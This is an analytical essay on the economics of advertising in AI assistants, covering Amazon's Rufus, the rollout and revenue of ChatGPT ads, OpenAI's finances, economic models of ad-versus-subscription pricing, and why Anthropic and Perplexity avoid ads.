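Suppose 100 ordinary product searches bring Amazon $75 in commissions and $20 from ads. If the assistant answers the same 100 requests with half as many ads, ad revenue falls to $10. Purchases then have to rise by a little over 13% to make up the difference. Before the cost of producing the answers, Amazon gains $35 if purchases rise by 60% and loses about $6 if they rise by 5%.

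Amazon's public claims imply that Rufus has a large effect on sales. In October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that 250 million customers had used Rufus that year and that people who used it while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. He also said Rufus was on track to add more than $10 billion in annualised sales. By February 2026, Amazon had raised the customer figure to more than 300 million and the sales figure to nearly $12 billion.

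The $12 billion is sales of goods, and Amazon keeps only part of it. If outside sellers made all the sales and paid a 15% commission, Amazon would receive $1.8 billion. A fall of less than 3% in its advertising revenue would cancel that out. Ad revenue showed no sign of such a fall in 2025, but an assistant can hold back ad revenue even while it grows, as the figures for Google show.

Amazon also began testing ads in the assistant in the United States in 2024, with sponsored products appearing among its recommendations. In November 2025, it introduced sponsored prompts, which are AI-written questions about an advertised product that a shopper can tap to get an answer. Amazon did not charge for these prompts at first, and it has not said how much ads in the assistant earn or how often they appear. A question such as "Is this machine quiet?" gives a seller a chance to persuade someone who is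 close to buying, so the price per click could be high. But the assistant must also remain useful to shoppers, who can read the negative reviews themselves.

### Shoppers who were going to buy anyway

Even if Rufus users are 60% more likely to buy, Rufus may not be the cause, because the people who use it may already be more likely to buy. Someone who asks whether a coffee machine fits under a 40-centimetre shelf has probably decided to buy one, while many people who never open the assistant are only browsing.

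This selection effect could produce the whole difference. Suppose serious shoppers buy on 30% of their visits and casual ones on 5%, whether or not they use the assistant. If 44% of the assistant's users are serious shoppers, users buy on 16% of visits. If 20% of non-users are serious, non-users buy on 10% of visits. Users are then 60% more likely to buy.

Selection could also make a simple comparison of users with non-users understate the assistant's effect, because people may turn to it when they are confused, and confused shoppers often give up. An overstatement seems more likely, because asking a detailed question takes effort and so may reflect an existing interest in buying, but the comparison can't show which is true.

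The $12 billion estimate is harder to judge because Amazon has not published the study behind it. If Rufus caused the entire 60% difference, 60 of every 160 purchases made with its help would be extra, and $12 billion of extra sales would mean total sales of $32 billion on those visits. That is only about $107 for each of the 300 million customers. Either most of them used Rufus very little, or Amazon credits it with much less than the full 60%. Crediting it with less would be sensible, and would make the $12 billion estimate more believable than the 60% figure.

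Some of Meta's figures have the same problem. EconoTimes reports that advertisers who followed the advice of Meta's AI business assistant got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that did not. A company that is about to expand has more reason to take advice and to buy more ads. The AdLlama experiment avoided this problem by assigning advertisers to a model at random. Amazon could do the same by hiding Rufus from randomly chosen shoppers for several months. This would also show whether the extra sales were purchases people would have made on Amazon a week later.

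Amazon might have reason to keep its assistant even if the result is disappointing, because shoppers can now use another company's. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's personal agent, Muse, in its first six weeks, and Zuckerberg said that shopping was its most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. An agent can choose a coffee machine for its owner without looking at a page of sponsored listings. Amazon may therefore accept less ad revenue when shoppers use its own assistant, since it would still earn the commission, rather than lose both to another company's assistant.

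## ChatGPT advertising: a new seller with no search business to protect

OpenAI has no search advertising to lose, so almost every dollar it earns from ads in ChatGPT is new revenue. It still took years to start selling ads. In May 2024, Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" for the company and said combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling", according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI announced a test on 16 January 2026, and the first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February.

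The most likely reason for the change is money. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, notes that OpenAI burned through about $8 billion in cash in 2025. Few of its users pay. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million subscribers.

OpenAI was already paying to answer users' questions, so putting an ad under an answer adds revenue at little extra cost. The ads are worthwhile if they earn more than the cost of selling and showing them plus any revenue lost from users they drive away. Ads in Google's AI Mode must also make up for the ad revenue Google loses when AI Mode replaces ordinary searches.

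### Below the answer

OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults who use the free version of ChatGPT or Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from anyone it believed to be under 18 and from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

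The first ads appeared at the bottom of answers, in a separate box labelled "sponsored". OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, if the user's settings allow, to past chats and ads the person has clicked or hidden. Someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers see total views and clicks, but not the conversations.

OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads will not influence answers. Asad Awan of OpenAI repeated in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

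OpenAI could keep this promise and still let advertising shape the product. The company decides how readily ChatGPT talks about products and how often it asks follow-up questions, and both affect how many ads OpenAI can sell. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March 2026, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Its rival Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and made fun of ChatGPT's in commercials during the February Super Bowl.

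### From paying for views to paying for clicks

OpenAI first charged about $60 per thousand times it showed an ad, and required advertisers to commit to six-figure budgets, according to Direct Agents' *Inside the ChatGPT Ads Beta*. Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* (2026) quotes a report that advertisers had to buy ads by phone, email and spreadsheet.

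Prices soon fell, and by late April some advertisers were paying $25 or less per thousand views. OpenAI had also begun to sell clicks at $3 to $5 each. On 5 May, it opened a self-service tool where any approved business could bid for clicks. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had tens of thousands of advertisers, and that most campaigns were billed per click or aimed at a result such as a sale.

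Charging by the click moves the risk of a bad ad from the advertiser to OpenAI. Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’* reports that one early advertiser's ads got clicks on 0.91% of views, compared with a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search ads in the same industry. At $60 per thousand views, each click cost the advertiser about $6.60. At $4 a click, the same thousand views would earn OpenAI only $36, so it now has a strong reason to show ads to people likely to click.

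### How $3 billion compares with a year's revenue

OpenAI has reported the growth of its ad business as an annualised run rate, which is recent revenue multiplied up to twelve months.

| 2026 | Annualised run rate | Equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | $8 million |
| 31 August | $1 billion | $83 million |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | $167 million |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | $250 million |

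The March figure is from EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). Axios described it as $100 million that OpenAI had taken in over six weeks. That would have been almost $900 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with an annual pace of $1 billion five months later. The last two figures are from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

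Expansion abroad explains part of the growth. *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI sold ads only in the United States until the spring, but in 63 countries by 24 September. OpenAI had given many advertisers free credits, but it told AdExchanger that the $1 billion run rate excludes them.

The $3 billion figure needs more caution because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, and advertisers bid up prices around it. It isn't clear how many days of revenue Friar multiplied to get that figure. If ads earned at the $3 billion pace for one week and the $2 billion pace for the other 51, a year's revenue would be $2.02 billion. But the pace had doubled in under three months before the holidays began. If growth continues at a similar rate, ads will bring in more than $3 billion in 2027 even if revenue drops back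 in January.

OpenAI will almost certainly miss its 2026 target for ad revenue. In April it said it expected $2.5 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had booked about $330 million by the end of August. Earning $250 million in each of the last four months would bring the total to $1.33 billion. OpenAI reached that pace only at the end of November, so about $1 billion is more likely.

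OpenAI's goal for 2030 is $100 billion in ad revenue. To reach that from $3 billion at the end of 2026, ad revenue would have to grow by about 140% a year for four years. EMARKETER forecasts that advertisers will spend only $5.4 billion on all chatbots in the United States in 2030, though OpenAI's goal is worldwide. That forecast already looks low, since OpenAI's worldwide holiday pace alone is more than half that amount.

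In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) concludes that OpenAI is not repeating Google's early history, although it clearly hopes for similar success. Google opened its self-service ad system in 2000 and first earned more than $1 billion in a year in 2003. OpenAI reached an annual pace of $1 billion much faster, but it started with an enormous audience and advertisers who already knew how to bid for clicks. Google was also profitable by 2003.

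### Three dollars a user

OpenAI says that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week. At the $3 billion pace, ads bring in about $3 a year per user. If an ordinary answer costs 0.3 cents, the low end of Thrad's estimate for a free query, $3 pays for 1,000 answers a year, or about 19 a week.

That is close to what people ask. Thrad assumed 15 billion free queries a week, or 780 a year for each of a billion users. At 0.3 cents each, those queries would cost $2.34 per user, which ads would cover at the holiday pace of $3 per user. At the pace before the holidays, $2 per user, ads would fall a little short. At 0.8 cents each, the top of Thrad's range, the queries would cost $6.24 per user, and even the holiday pace would cover less than half of that.

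Individual users differ widely from the average. A long reasoning answer that costs 9 cents to serve costs as much as 30 ordinary answers, so $3 would pay for only 33 long ones. Revenue varies at least as much, because advertisers pay more to reach people in rich countries. If an eighth of users were American and brought in two-thirds of the revenue, each American would earn OpenAI $16 a year and each of the other users a little over $1.

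Google earns far more from each user, although the size of the gap is uncertain because it does not publish how many people use its search engine. The table is based on an assumed 4 to 5 billion users.

| Rough yearly figures | ChatGPT ads | Google Search & other |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 billion | $253 billion |
| Users | 1 billion a week | 4–5 billion (assumed) |
| Revenue per user | $3 | $50–$63 |
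| Queries | 780 billion (Thrad, free only) | over 5 trillion |
| Revenue per query | 0.4 cents | about 5 cents |

On these figures, Google earns about 13 times as much per query as ChatGPT and about 17 to 21 times as much per user. The comparison favors Google because its revenue includes some ads outside search, and part of that revenue goes to traffic acquisition costs. Google has also had 25 years to recruit advertisers, while OpenAI had been selling ads in most of its countries for only a few months. However, the comparison also favors ChatGPT in one way, because its $3 billion is a holiday peak.

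Some of the gap is likely to last. People ask ChatGPT to check an essay, fix a spreadsheet or talk through an argument with a friend, and few advertisers will pay much to appear beside those conversations. People use Google more often to find a shop, a hotel or a company's website.

OpenAI can still raise its revenue per query by showing more ads. At $36 per thousand views, it would need about 83 billion ad views a year to earn $3 billion, or one ad for roughly every nine free answers. It already shows ads often in some subjects. They appeared in 47% of US desktop users' chats about video gaming and were becoming more common in conversations about shopping, according to *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026).

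### What advertisers got for their money

Most of the published results are poor. In one campaign that the agency GrowthLine described to Localogy, ChatGPT showed a client's ads more than 46,000 times. Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that 314 people clicked, at $8.12 a click, and one became a sales lead, so that lead cost $2,550. Those who clicked also tended to leave the client's site quickly.

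One lead is too few to estimate the average cost of a lead. An advertiser whose true average was $850 a lead would get one or none from that budget about a fifth of the time. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* describes an even smaller test, in which a Canadian agency spent $415 and got nearly 9,000 views but found no interested buyers.

Broader US data show a similar pattern. *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (Southern, 2026) reports that visits from ChatGPT ads brought advertisers a fraction of the revenue per visit that paid search did, and that most advertisers got no sales from them. Many of those advertisers may have been running small tests like the Canadian one. Even before the ads began, online shops earned less per visitor from ordinary ChatGPT links than from most other sources, though more than from social media ads.

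A visit that earns less can still be good value if the click is cheap enough. If a $3 Google click leads to $12 of sales on average and a ChatGPT click leads to $3, the ChatGPT click gives the same return at 75 cents. At the $8.12 that GrowthLine's client paid, the click would cost more than the sales it produced. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, advises businesses to judge the ads by good leads and sales, because cheap clicks and comparisons with Google's click rates can both mislead.

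OpenAI's own examples are more favorable. It chose to cite an online shop that made three dollars of sales for each dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. That would be an excellent result for a software company, but a shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs would have lost 10 cents for each dollar spent on ads.

Natural Intelligence, which owns the financial comparison site BestMoney, is a more useful favourable case. Constantin (2026) reports the company's result in the title, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions*. A conversion here might be a loan application. One percent is a respectable share for an advertising channel less than a year old, and finance is one of the most valuable subjects in search. Whether the ads were a good deal depends on whether they took more or less than 1% of the company's budget.

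The company's marketing chief, Hila Gil-Dotan, wants advertisers to measure "lift, not last click". Last-click measurement credits a sale entirely to the final link the customer used. Lift is the number of extra sales an ad causes, which an advertiser can estimate by showing the ad to some people and not others.

The sales that last-click attribution credits to ChatGPT ads can differ a great deal from the sales those ads cause. Someone might see an ad for a savings account in ChatGPT, think about it for a week, then search for the bank on Google and click the bank's ad there. Last click credits Google, which is also paid for the click. But last click can also overstate the effect of a ChatGPT ad, when the person who clicked it would have opened the account anyway.

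AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* reports that the measurement company Lifesight needs about six months of data to estimate how ads in ChatGPT affect sales through other channels. Its co-founder, Rajeev Nair, expects spending on the ads to stay in "test" budgets until then. Buyers also complained about crude targeting. For example, advertisers could describe the conversations they wanted to target in a "context hint", but had almost no guidance on how to write one.

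Rapid revenue growth doesn't yet show that the ads work. Agencies told AdExchanger that clients see value in being early and that buyers like new things. At least for the first year, tens of thousands of businesses running small tests would produce about as much growth as a smaller number that had found the ads profitable. The share of advertisers who renew after their first test would show which is happening, but OpenAI has not published it.

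### How much of the money came from Google

Advertisers could be paying for ChatGPT ads out of their Google budgets, but nobody has shown how much. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*, finds that neither revenue figures nor surveys show the amount.

ChatGPT's ad revenue is too small to have hurt Google much so far. It was probably about $250 million in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had come from Google Search, Google's search revenue would have been 0.4% lower as a result, whereas growth in that revenue slowed by about five percentage points. At the $3 billion annual pace, Google could be losing at most a little over 1% of its search revenue.

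Google can lose more revenue when users move to ChatGPT than when advertisers do. When someone asks ChatGPT which laptop to buy, Google loses the chance to sell an ad on that search, whether or not ChatGPT sells one. On the figures above, OpenAI would earn less than a tenth as much from the question as Google earns from an average search, so most of the advertising revenue would disappear or move to places such as Instagram and Amazon. This would hurt Google more than advertisers, who may reach the same person elsewhere.

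### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

Advertising can cover a much larger share of OpenAI's cost of answering questions than of its total costs, most of which are for research. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times also verified.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Of which paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
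|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

Cost of revenue is the closest of these to the cost of serving users. It was 57% of revenue in 2025, down from 72% the year before, so OpenAI's gross margin rose from 28% to 43%. Both margins are imprecise measures of the cost of answering users, because the payments to Microsoft probably include its contractual share of OpenAI's revenue as well as computing, and OpenAI may count some of the cost of free users as marketing.

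OpenAI spent more on research and development than it earned in revenue, and over half of that spending went to Microsoft, most likely for training models. Its other costs alone exceeded revenue by $1.7 billion. An extra $3 billion from ads would have produced a profit of about $1.3 billion before research and development, but with that spending included, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of $17.9 billion, down from $20.9 billion.

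Much of OpenAI's widely quoted $38.5 billion loss for 2025 involved no spending. OpenAI changed its corporate structure that year, and some of its investors held rights they could convert into shares. Those rights became more valuable as the company's value rose, and accounting rules required OpenAI to record the increase as a $41.6 billion loss. With the operating loss and some smaller items, this produced a net loss of $60.4 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of that to other owners' stakes, leaving $38.5 billion.

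OpenAI's operating loss, which excludes the accounting adjustment, was $20.9 billion, so TechSpot can't be right when it suggests that the underlying loss was about $8 billion without the adjustment. The $8 billion matches the cash that Olson says OpenAI burned. A company can lose more than it burns when it pays staff partly in shares, collects money from customers in advance or has not yet paid its bills. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.6 billion.

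### Cash and computing to 2030

OpenAI's cash gap had also grown by 2026. The company was on track to burn $45 billion that year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Added to revenue of about $35 billion, the 2026 burn implies cash spending of around $80 billion, roughly four times the 2025 amount. Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year would cover less than two weeks of that spending.

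Ads were also growing while the rest of the business had stalled. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's total annualised revenue at $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and revenue for the quarter was running almost 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The run rate for ads rose by at least several hundred million dollars in those two months, so revenue from everything else must have been flat or slightly down, though a total rounded to $50 billion could hide a small rise.

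One cause may be temporary. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* reports that OpenAI released new models on 17 November and mistakenly undercharged subscribers for using them. Because this happened in November, it can't explain October.

OpenAI expects its revenue to grow far beyond this. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation in which the company expected to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. In February, it had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, which may have covered less. It expected revenue to reach $350 billion in 2030 and negative free cash flow to total $278 billion over the five years. The cash flow forecast had improved since May, even though planned spending had risen, because partners finance much of the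 construction. The Information's figures for 2026 and 2027 would account for $85 billion of the $278 billion.

If ads do bring in $100 billion in 2030, they will supply more than a quarter of that revenue. If OpenAI has 2 billion weekly users by then, twice as many as in 2026, it would need to earn $50 in ad revenue from each. That is about 17 times what it was earning per user at the 2026 holiday peak and roughly what Google search earns per user now.

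## Choosing between advertising and subscriptions for AI answers

A company that sells both subscriptions and ads can also cannibalise its own subscriptions. Some subscribers will stop paying if the free plan with ads is good enough, and some users will leave for another assistant if it carries too many ads.

ChatGPT's Free and Go plans both carry ads, but Go offers more use and a longer memory for $8 a month. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) lists the ad-free plans, Plus and Pro, at $20 and $200 a month, though OpenAI may have changed its prices since. Each subscriber who drops from Plus to Free costs OpenAI $240 a year in subscription revenue. Ads bring in about $3 a year per user even at the holiday pace, so replacing one lost Plus subscription takes the ad revenue from 80 users. If 12.5 million of OpenAI's roughly 50 million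 subscribers dropped from Plus to Free, the lost subscription revenue would equal all $3 billion of ad revenue.

### When an ad is worth showing

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, each time a free user asks a question, whether to put an ad in the answer. The decision depends on the user's history, which the model reduces to three variables:

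- experience, which grows each time the user reads an answer without an ad;
- ad exposure, which grows each time the user reads an answer with one;
- whether the user has subscribed.

An answer costs the same to produce with or without an ad, but it earns money only if it has an ad and the user reads it. The user may leave for good after each question. More experience makes this less likely, and more exposure to ads makes it more likely. Once experience passes a threshold, the user subscribes, and from then on the company earns the subscription price minus the cost of serving them. An ad-free answer can therefore earn money later by making the user more likely to subscribe.

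Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy is a cutoff rule. The company should show the ad only if

chance the user reads the answer × ad revenue ≥ future profit after an ad-free answer − future profit after an answer with an ad

with future profit discounted because it arrives later. In an example with invented numbers, showing an ad earns 3.6 cents on average. A subscriber is worth $200 more than a free user, and a free user who stays is worth $5. An ad raises the chance that the user leaves by 1 in 1,000.

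| Illustrative values for one answer | User far from subscribing | User close to subscribing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of subscribing after an ad-free answer | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Value of that chance | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| Value of avoiding a departure | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Long-term value of leaving out the ad | 1.5 cents | 10.5 cents |
| Ad revenue | 3.6 cents | 3.6 cents |
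| Best choice | show the ad | leave it out |

Showing an ad and leaving it out are worth the same to the company when an ad-free answer raises the chance of subscribing by about 1 in 6,500. If an ad on a question about loans earned 15 cents, the company should show it even to the user who is close to subscribing. If each ad raised the other user's chance of leaving by 1 in 100, the company should leave the ad out for that user too.

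The effect of inference cost is less clear. An answer costs the same with or without an ad, so the cost affects the choice between them only through future profit. Zhang and colleagues prove that when free answers become more expensive, the company should show fewer ads to people who are about to subscribe, because it gains more by moving them off the free plan. In their simulation, however, the share of free users who got ad-free answers under the best policy fell from 93% to 64% when the cost rose. The simulation charges the cost only to ad-free answers, whereas OpenAI pays for a ChatGPT answer whether or not an ad appears below it.

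The simulation also overstates how readily people subscribe. In all eight market conditions that Zhang and colleagues tried, never showing ads earned more than always showing them. But under the best policy, 43% to 95% of simulated users subscribed within 20 questions, whereas about one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. Because so few people subscribe, most free users are probably in the left-hand column of the table.

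The model's weakest point is its treatment of how ads affect the decision to subscribe. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues assume that ad exposure lowers the threshold for subscribing, because people pay to escape the ads, but in an appendix that treats subscribing as random, they assume that ad exposure makes subscribing less likely. Both effects are plausible, and a company that doesn't know which is larger can't apply the rule with much confidence.

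### How good to make the free plan

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company that chooses each plan's quality, ads and price. Users differ only in θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value quality. A plan with quality q and ad intensity α, also between 0 and 1, is worth θq(1 − δα) to a user before subtracting the price. δ is the share of quality that users lose when α = 1, perhaps because they trust the answers less or hold back personal details.

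Quality costs the company kq²/2 per user, so each improvement costs more than the last. Ad revenue per user is

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

The first term grows with answer quality, assuming that better answers help the company match ads to people. The second term is what the ads would earn regardless of quality, and each increase in ad intensity adds less to it than the one before.

The company can't see each user's θ, so it has to set plans and prices that lead users to choose the plan meant for them. If it improves the cheap plan, some premium users will switch to it unless the company also cuts the premium price. If θ is spread evenly, a company that sells only subscriptions offers nothing to the half of users with the lowest θ, because it would lose more by cutting the premium price than those users would pay.

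Advertising changes this. The table shows the formulas' results for one set of values that Ji and colleagues plot (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15), with k = 1.

| Users, ranked by how much they value quality | Ads | Quality, compared with a subscription-only company |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | full load | none in either case |
| 25% to 67% | full load | higher |
| 67% to 85% | reduced load | lower |
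| Top 15% | none | the same |

People in the second group gain, and many of them would otherwise have had no useful service. Everyone above them loses, including people who never see an ad. The top 15% get the same service as before, but the company can charge them more because the plans below theirs have become worse alternatives. At these values, the person who values quality most pays about 5% more.

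Cheaper inference improves the free plan without reducing its ads. If the unit cost k halves, the company doubles the quality it gives the second group and keeps the ad load at its maximum, while the ad-free group grows from 15% of users to 22%. The lowest quarter still gets nothing useful, because the point at which service begins doesn't depend on k. Because cost rises with the square of quality, the company also spends twice as much on each user in the second group. Bills in the industry have similarly grown so far as tokens have become cheaper.

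Ad revenue can also rise, even though nobody sees more ads, because each ad appears beside a better answer. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, halving the cost raised total ad revenue by about 3.6%. In an extension where better answers bring in far more ad revenue, the company offers no paid plans and gives everyone its best service with a full load of ads, which is roughly how ordinary web search has long worked.

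These results depend on λ being positive. If better answers earned no extra ad revenue, the company would again give the lower half of users nothing useful. Ji and colleagues point out that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI use the content of conversations to match ads, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove that better answers raise ad revenue. Better answers could reduce ad revenue, making λ negative, when they let readers decide what to buy before seeing an ad, as AI Mode's answers can.

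The model also assumes a single seller, so an unhappy user can only switch plans or stop using AI. A real Plus subscriber can also move to Claude or Gemini, which limits how far OpenAI can raise the price of its ad-free plans or weaken the plans below them. Rivals could also force OpenAI to offer a better free plan than ads can pay for, particularly Google, which can draw on profits from search. Ji and colleagues find the same pattern of price changes in a simple version with competition, but they don't work out how competitors would respond to one another's prices.

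Zhang and colleagues do account for users leaving for rivals, and they conclude that stronger rivals should lead a company to show fewer ads. That conclusion partly assumes that competition doesn't erode the long-term advantage of ad-free answers. If users are likely to leave soon whatever the company does, it has less reason to give up ad revenue now to keep them.

### One to six ads per search

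Neither model uses real data on how people react to ads. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports an experiment on this, though in an app store. The store serves Android phones in an Asian country and has over 70% of the market. For 66 days from September 2023, it randomly assigned 5.06 million users to see a fixed number of ads, from one to six, above the ordinary results of each search. Advertisers paid when someone installed their app.

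| Ads per search | Revenue per user | App installs per user | Share of users searching on a given day | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| 2 | +16% | −1% | −0.6% | +0.4% |
| 3 | +25% | −2% | −1.2% | +3.1% |
| 4 | +30% | −3% | −1.6% | +3.3% |
| 5 | +38% | −4% | −2.0% | +2.7% |
| 6 | +43% | −5% | −2.2% | +3.3% |

The second ad added more revenue than any later one. At six ads, departing users would have to cut the store's revenue by a further 30% to cancel out the gain from the extra ads, and daily use fell by only 2.2% in two months. The decline was still getting slightly worse among people who saw four or more ads, so 66 days of data don't show how far use would eventually fall.

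People searched more when the results got worse, probably because they had to try again to find the app they wanted. So if AI features increase the number of queries, as Google claims, the cause could be either new uses or unsatisfying answers.

Individual queries differ widely from the averages. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan split 10,000 queries into thirds by how often people installed the top ad. In the lowest third, extra ads brought in no extra revenue, and showing three or four earned less than showing one. In the highest third, revenue rose steadily with each ad. The store later tested a system that chose the number of ads for each query based on recent results. It earned about as much as always showing five ads and produced about 3% more installs. In AI answers, too, ads are probably worth showing for only some queries, which is consistent with the cutoff rule.

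The size of the losses is a less reliable guide to ChatGPT. Most people in that country had no other app store they wanted to use, whereas a ChatGPT user can open a rival in seconds, so many more users could leave. On the other hand, each extra ad in the store pushed an ordinary result down the page, while ChatGPT's first ads appeared below a complete answer.

The store also had no subscriptions to lose. If more ads raised ChatGPT's yearly ad revenue per user by the same 43%, from $3 to $4.29, OpenAI would gain $1.29 per user. That gain would disappear if one user in 186 left instead of subscribing to Plus, and it would double if the same number subscribed to avoid the ads.

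### What people say they would choose

In Rosendo-Rios and Shukla's first experiment, 306 Americans imagined that ChatGPT was introducing new plans and picked one. Some could choose only between a limited free plan and a $20 subscription. The others could also choose an ad-supported free plan with the full capabilities of the latest model.

| Plan chosen | Two plans offered | Three plans offered |
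|---|---|---|
| Limited, free, no ads | 66% | 18% |
| Full capabilities, free, with ads | not offered | 70% |
| Full capabilities, $20 a month, no ads | 34% | 12% |

If people really behaved this way, the new plan would reduce subscription revenue per person from $6.74 a month to $2.31. To make up the difference, each person on the ad plan would have to bring in about $76 a year from ads, roughly 25 times what ChatGPT earned per user at its holiday peak.

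Participants did not have to pay for the plan they chose in the survey, and they had not yet seen any ads. Only 16% of them paid for an AI service, so the 34% who picked the subscription in the two-plan version is probably higher than the share who would pay for it. The evidence that existing subscribers would downgrade is weaker still. Only 33 subscribers saw the ad plan, and 18 of them chose to downgrade. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

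A second experiment added a $10 plan with ads, similar to ChatGPT Go. This time the 45 subscribers who rated all four plans clearly preferred the ad-free subscription, giving it an average score of 72, against 40 for the free plan with ads. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that offering two plans with ads keeps subscribers from downgrading. Comparing the two experiments can't establish that, because they also made the free plan worse in the second, with an ad after every search and no access to new features. They also asked for ratings instead of a single choice.

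A simpler explanation that fits both experiments is that many people subscribe mainly for better answers, and will accept ads if they can get the same answers free. That would explain why OpenAI reserves some capabilities for its paid plans, as Ji and colleagues' model predicts. The $10 plan was the least popular in the second experiment, even among free users. This isn't encouraging for Go, but Go is cheaper, and people may judge a real plan differently.

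### Companies that turned ads down

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic explains its promise to keep Claude free of ads with the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. Unlike an ad-free assistant, one that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell as well as something that might help. Anthropic argues that even a separate ad beside the answer would give the company an incentive to keep people talking, when the most useful conversation may be short. It also expects ads to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on them.

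There is some evidence that ads reduce trust. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin, Lin and Zhang in which people trusted an AI less when it labelled a product they had asked for as an ad. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. OpenAI's contrary report about its own ads gave no figures.

Anthropic's promise costs it less than the same promise would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and developers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came entirely from metered use and subscriptions. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000 and that business users who don't write code bring in an average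 of just under $75 a month each. Even half of that would be 150 times what ChatGPT earns from ads per user. Anthropic therefore has good reason to avoid anything that might make these customers doubt its answers.

Perplexity, a much smaller company that answers questions from web pages, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in the United States in late 2024 and was phasing ads out by early 2026. Its executives said ads could make people doubt the answers, which is close to Anthropic's reasoning. But Perplexity had earned very little from ads, so it gave up little by stopping. Advertisers want a large audience, and Perplexity had far fewer users than Google or ChatGPT. Perplexity now relies on subscribers and business customers, and the main thing it sells them is accurate answers.

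Neither company has shown that an ad-free assistant can support a free audience as large as ChatGPT's, but Anthropic could probably afford to serve one. Thrad's estimate of the annual cost of ChatGPT's free queries equals 3% to 9% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Getting enough chips might be harder than paying for them, since Anthropic has already had to buy computing power at short notice for its paying customers. Anthropic has also left open the possibility of changing its ad-free policy, saying that it will explain its reasons openly if it ever needs to reconsider.

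## Whether the revenue covers the infrastructure spending

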